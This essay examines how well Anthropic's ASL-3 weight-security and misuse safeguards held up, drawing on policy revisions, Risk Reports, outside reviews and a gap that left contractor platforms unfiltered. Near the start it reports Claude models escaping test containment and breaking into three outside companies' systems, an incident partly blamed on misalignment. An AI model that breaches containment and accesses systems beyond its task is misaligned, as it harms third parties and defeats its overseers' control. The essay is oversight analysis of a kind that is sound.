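Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments and accessed the systems of three outside companies. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that the company later blamed both security faults and misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways it had not intended. As at OpenAI, these were failures to contain a model, and the ASL-3 finding on weight theft did not cover containment.

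Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation could obtain internal records that critics have never seen. But if it is about how the companies contain models during tests, a finding against them would not show that their weights were easy to steal.

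### Why the absence of a known theft proves little

No theft of a leading Claude or GPT model's weights appears to have become public. A defender of the companies could reasonably cite this as weak evidence in their favor.

Suppose that a company with poor security has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the public learns of half of such thefts. Then 90% of poorly protected companies would get through the year without a known theft. If 99% of well-protected companies would do the same, a year without a known theft should raise someone's confidence that a company is well protected from 50% to only about 52%. These numbers are made up, but the result will be similar whenever thefts are rare or easy to hide.

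Even Habryka thought it unlikely that a cloud host would try to take Claude's weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has to notice the copying itself. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies Claude broke into did not notice. An AI developer presumably watches its weights more closely than those companies watched their systems, but OpenAI took days to notice what its own models were doing.

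The public also mostly hears about intruders who want attention. People familiar with Cathedral's plans said it wanted to draw attention to AI companies' security problems. 凤凰网 reported that hackers who broke into OpenAI in September with Claude's help also warned that the industry was unprepared. A foreign government or rival company that had copied a model would have good reason to keep that quiet and use the model.

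If someone had posted a leading model's weights online for anyone to download, people would almost certainly have noticed. The absence of such a leak is therefore somewhat reassuring about the danger of many people getting an unguarded model, but it is much weaker evidence that no well-organized group has a private copy.

A company could test directly whether its model weights can be stolen. It could hire a team with the skills of a criminal gang, give it an ordinary employee's laptop, and ask it to copy a large dummy file protected in the same way as the weights. If the team failed after months of trying, or set off alarms early, that would be much better evidence that the company's security works than a year without a known theft.

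## What reviewers with inside access could check

If a company hired a team to try to steal a dummy copy of its weights, it would probably keep the results private, so outsiders could learn from them only if the company gave someone access. Greenblatt, Habryka and the Midas Project had no such access and worked mostly from published documents. A reviewer with confidential records could settle some, but not all, of the questions they raised.

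| Open question | What the public evidence supports | What an inside reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic fall short of its old insider requirement before May 14, 2025? | Anthropic narrowed the requirement eight days before declaring that it met the standard | When it decided it could not clear Opus 4, and who could request access to weights that day |
| Could a cloud host copy the weights? | Three large hosts offer Claude to their customers | Contracts, hardware settings and the results of any test attacks |
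| Does "insider" include a host's staff? | The policy's layout suggests that it doesn't | What the drafters meant, though not what the public was entitled to understand |
| Do the misuse filters run everywhere they should? | Very little | Every route by which people reach the models, compared with the routes the filters cover |

None of the public disputes was about the last question, but it is where Anthropic later found a serious failure.

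### What version 3 of the policy kept

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections are in the first group. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a lightly edited April update, commits Anthropic to keeping classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, controlling who is exempt from them, continuing to search for jailbreaks, and maintaining various security measures. The company may change the details as long as the protections stay equally robust.

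Anthropic no longer promises the result those measures are supposed to achieve. Under version 2.2, it had to be highly protected against a list of attackers. The newer policy only recommends that developers show that misuse or theft wouldn't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but says it can't guarantee that it will. A critic who proved that a criminal gang could steal Claude would therefore show only that Anthropic's expectation was wrong, not that it had broken a requirement.

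Anthropic moved the tougher standards for future models into the second group. According to GovAI, an AI governance research organization, these include RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing weights. Anthropic also dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. And it removed language implying that it would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

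### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as part of "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In an online discussion of the policy's rewrite, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had routinely told people to hold the company to its thresholds. In 2023, an employee had called it lazy to doubt that the policy contained clear conditions for a pause. The critic accepted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the conditions whenever it likes.

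The employee replied that he had defended the clarity of the text and that nobody had been discussing whether it might change. He also said that such policies were supposed to lead to regulation, but regulation had become very unlikely, so the new version relied on transparency instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that. He defended the rewrite on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in front. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, but doubted that anyone could specify them well in advance. He also credited the old policy with getting Anthropic to build stronger jailbreak defenses and security than it otherwise would have.

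Another reason Anthropic gave was that, under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first disliked the rewrite but later viewed it more favorably. They reasoned that if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better to say so than to leave the promise in place and invoke its escape clause for competition. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

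The critic was right about what Anthropic had led people to expect, and Karnofsky largely admitted it. Williams and Freund make a good case that honesty about the change was better than the alternatives. But a policy based on transparency depends on the quality of the company's reports, so it matters a great deal who can check them.

### When Anthropic must let an outsider in

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its regular Risk Reports. Version 3.1 requires an external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions.

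The first condition concerns the research threshold, not weapons or theft. If Anthropic's models were below that threshold, it could black out everything important about weight security and have no duty to show the full text to anyone outside the company.

The rules for a required review are good. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a copy with only the redactions the law requires. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they agree with its reasons for withholding material. They may criticize the company freely but can't reveal confidential details.

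Anthropic justifies requiring so little by saying that no established organizations do this work. GovAI's critique answered that a promise to hire such organizations would help create them, and that in the meantime Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust had not requested one by the time the second Risk Report came out in August.

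The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raised a timing problem, since Risk Reports follow a calendar rather than model releases. It also noted that Karnofsky saw it as an advantage that the reports don't delay releases. That probably makes them more candid, because no launch depends on their wording. But a reviewer may then find a weakness months after customers have started using the model.

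### Weight security in the first Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes ten security controls. Some had been known since May 2025, such as the limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Others address stolen passwords and accounts. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

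The report also says that the weights take up multiple terabytes. At the made-up rate of one megabyte per second used earlier, copying three terabytes would take about 35 days. Anthropic hasn't published the real limit, so readers can't tell whether a theft would take weeks or hours.

The report comes close to answering Greenblatt on insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic justified leaving "sophisticated insiders" out of the standard by arguing that they added little to the risk. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them, and against the most capable states, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible, because it suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to promise much more about its own staff. It doesn't prove that Anthropic breached the old requirement, since that covered only "most" insider risk and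 outsiders don't know how Anthropic measured it.

The definition of an insider is no clearer than before. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", which suggests that these are separate groups. The next keeps the May 2025 definition, under which being able to request temporary access is enough for exclusion. An unskilled engineer who can only request temporary access is therefore out of scope under the second wording but arguably in scope under the first. Neither appendix gives the number of insiders or specifies whether an insider can work for another company.

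The report strengthens one of Habryka's premises. It lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as places where Anthropic serves Claude Opus 4.6, a model that needs ASL-3 protection. It also includes corporate espionage among the threats that Anthropic's security program is meant to stop. Anthropic left that threat out of the corresponding entry in its new policy, but it promises there to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to report the differences. Habryka's argument can therefore still rest on a commitment from Anthropic, although a weaker one than he started from.

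It is still unclear whether the cloud companies that host Anthropic's model weights could take them. Anthropic lists physical attacks and compromised cloud infrastructure among the routes it considers. But some of its controls, such as those that stop anyone from saving weights outside approved storage, depend on the cloud company's own tools. Such a control should stop a thief with a stolen Anthropic login, but it is much less reassuring against the company that runs the tools.

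For public safety, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title, and part of a note about two-party control. An inside reviewer could find out whether the missing text deals with hosts, which can't be determined from the ten published controls.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic used the report to revise its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers.

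The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors, hired through outside vendors, talk to its models and rate the answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The vendors vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that the safeguards are meant to stop.

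The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off two layers of the defense, the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations.

This failure is clearer than any the critics had found from outside, and it began with the first ASL-3 declaration. Version 2.2 required vetting and compensating controls for anyone who got weaker safeguards. Anthropic could argue that contractors who help improve a model are part of its internal operations. Even so, it is hard to see how 50,000 people whom it hadn't vetted, and whose flagged conversations it wasn't recording, would have met that requirement.

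Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably hadn't increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

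That conclusion is probably right, but the check was weakest where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have gotten hired by a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. That person's questions would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged red-teaming ones, and ten of the 378 belonged to an attacker, there was about a 43% chance that the sample included none of the ten. Even if it had included one, a reader might not have recognized it as an attacker's.

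In April, Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it, and found that nobody had taken model weights.

Anthropic raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. It deserves credit for publishing this, since apparently no outsider would otherwise have known. Zvi Mowshowitz admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong to be skeptical of the reports. He called the new information a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

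An inside reviewer probably wouldn't have found the gap on the contractor platforms just by reading the unredacted February report, because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the report. Reviewers who rely on a company's documents tend to miss the risks that the company missed. To find this gap, a reviewer would have had to list every way to reach the models and check each one, or simply ask a forbidden question from a contractor's account.

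Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft August report misrepresented or left out anything. Claude took 24 minutes and described the section it reviewed as largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was especially informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called its criticisms fair and published them. Few human reviewers get that much access, but Claude has a conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, because Anthropic trained it.

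### What METR reviewed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done the most visible reviews with confidential material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the version meant for the public with the full text.

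METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic's report included an appendix on weight security, so METR presumably saw more about those controls than the public did. But METR was assessing whether Claude might sabotage something, not whether a criminal or a cloud company could steal the model.

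METR's next review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was more critical. The February Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research so fast that it led to catastrophe, but METR found that the report's section on automated R&D didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

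That objection soon looked important. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On November 5, after examining internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The two figures don't directly conflict, because the first measures the speed of research and the second measures how quickly models improve. In a separate review in November, METR said the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

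An outside critic could hardly have made that finding, because it depended on data that Anthropic doesn't publish. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, since METR had already shown that it would criticize the company.

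Neither the 2025 pilot nor the November finding was an audit of ASL-3 safeguards, and METR wasn't examining whether the weapons classifiers worked or whether anyone could steal the weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, not these safeguards. Several of these reviews took place while the contractor platforms were running without filters, but METR had no particular reason to check those platforms.

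The November work may indirectly lead to a broader review. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. At that threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for Risk Reports to have at least one "disinterested" external reviewer. If the reviewer covers the whole of the next report, the review should include the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic discusses its ASL-3 protections.

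### Who has examined the ASL-3 safeguards

Government testers have come closest to an inside review of the misuse safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the company's defenses under agreements with it, and CAISI later tested Fable 5's. Such tests can show how hard a classifier is to beat, but they wouldn't normally reveal that it was switched off elsewhere, as it was for the contractors.

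On security, the main things reviewers could check are the outside audits of the initial ASL-3 design, which Anthropic mentioned in May 2025 but did not publish. In October 2024, the company also planned to hire outside specialists to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. The results of those simulations would be far more useful to a reviewer than another list of controls.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has reviewed one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, cites that review as an example of what an assessor can do with all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions. It focuses on whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections, not whether the existing ones work.

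The same critique shows how far public evidence can go. Its writers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. But they worked out that the main tests may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three judging the model's help with chemical weapons. They also estimated that in one automated test, human participants had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. They could see that the evidence was thin, but they couldn't read the experts' notes to find out whether it was misleading. They were particularly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given third parties a near-final version of the model to study other dangers.

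### The release pause and evaluators inside laboratories

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The admission is notable because Anthropic had said in every earlier declaration that its safeguards were good enough to release a model. The pause applies to new models, so it doesn't establish that the filters on existing ones are inadequate.

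When the pause ends, Anthropic could publish what was wrong with the filters and let an outside team confirm the improvement, which would give people much better evidence than they had in May 2025. If it only announces that the filters are now good enough, people will again have to rely on the company's own assessment.

Amodei also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic (2026) had already argued in June that transparency alone was not enough for advanced AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, but that is a weaker objection to inspecting the few companies that already train the most capable models.

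Evaluators working inside an AI lab could make checks that reviewers with only documents can't, such as asking who had requested access to the model weights that week, watching a hired team try to copy a dummy file, or using a contractor's account to see whether the filters respond. But they would need the right to choose what to inspect without asking the company first, and to publish findings the company disliked.
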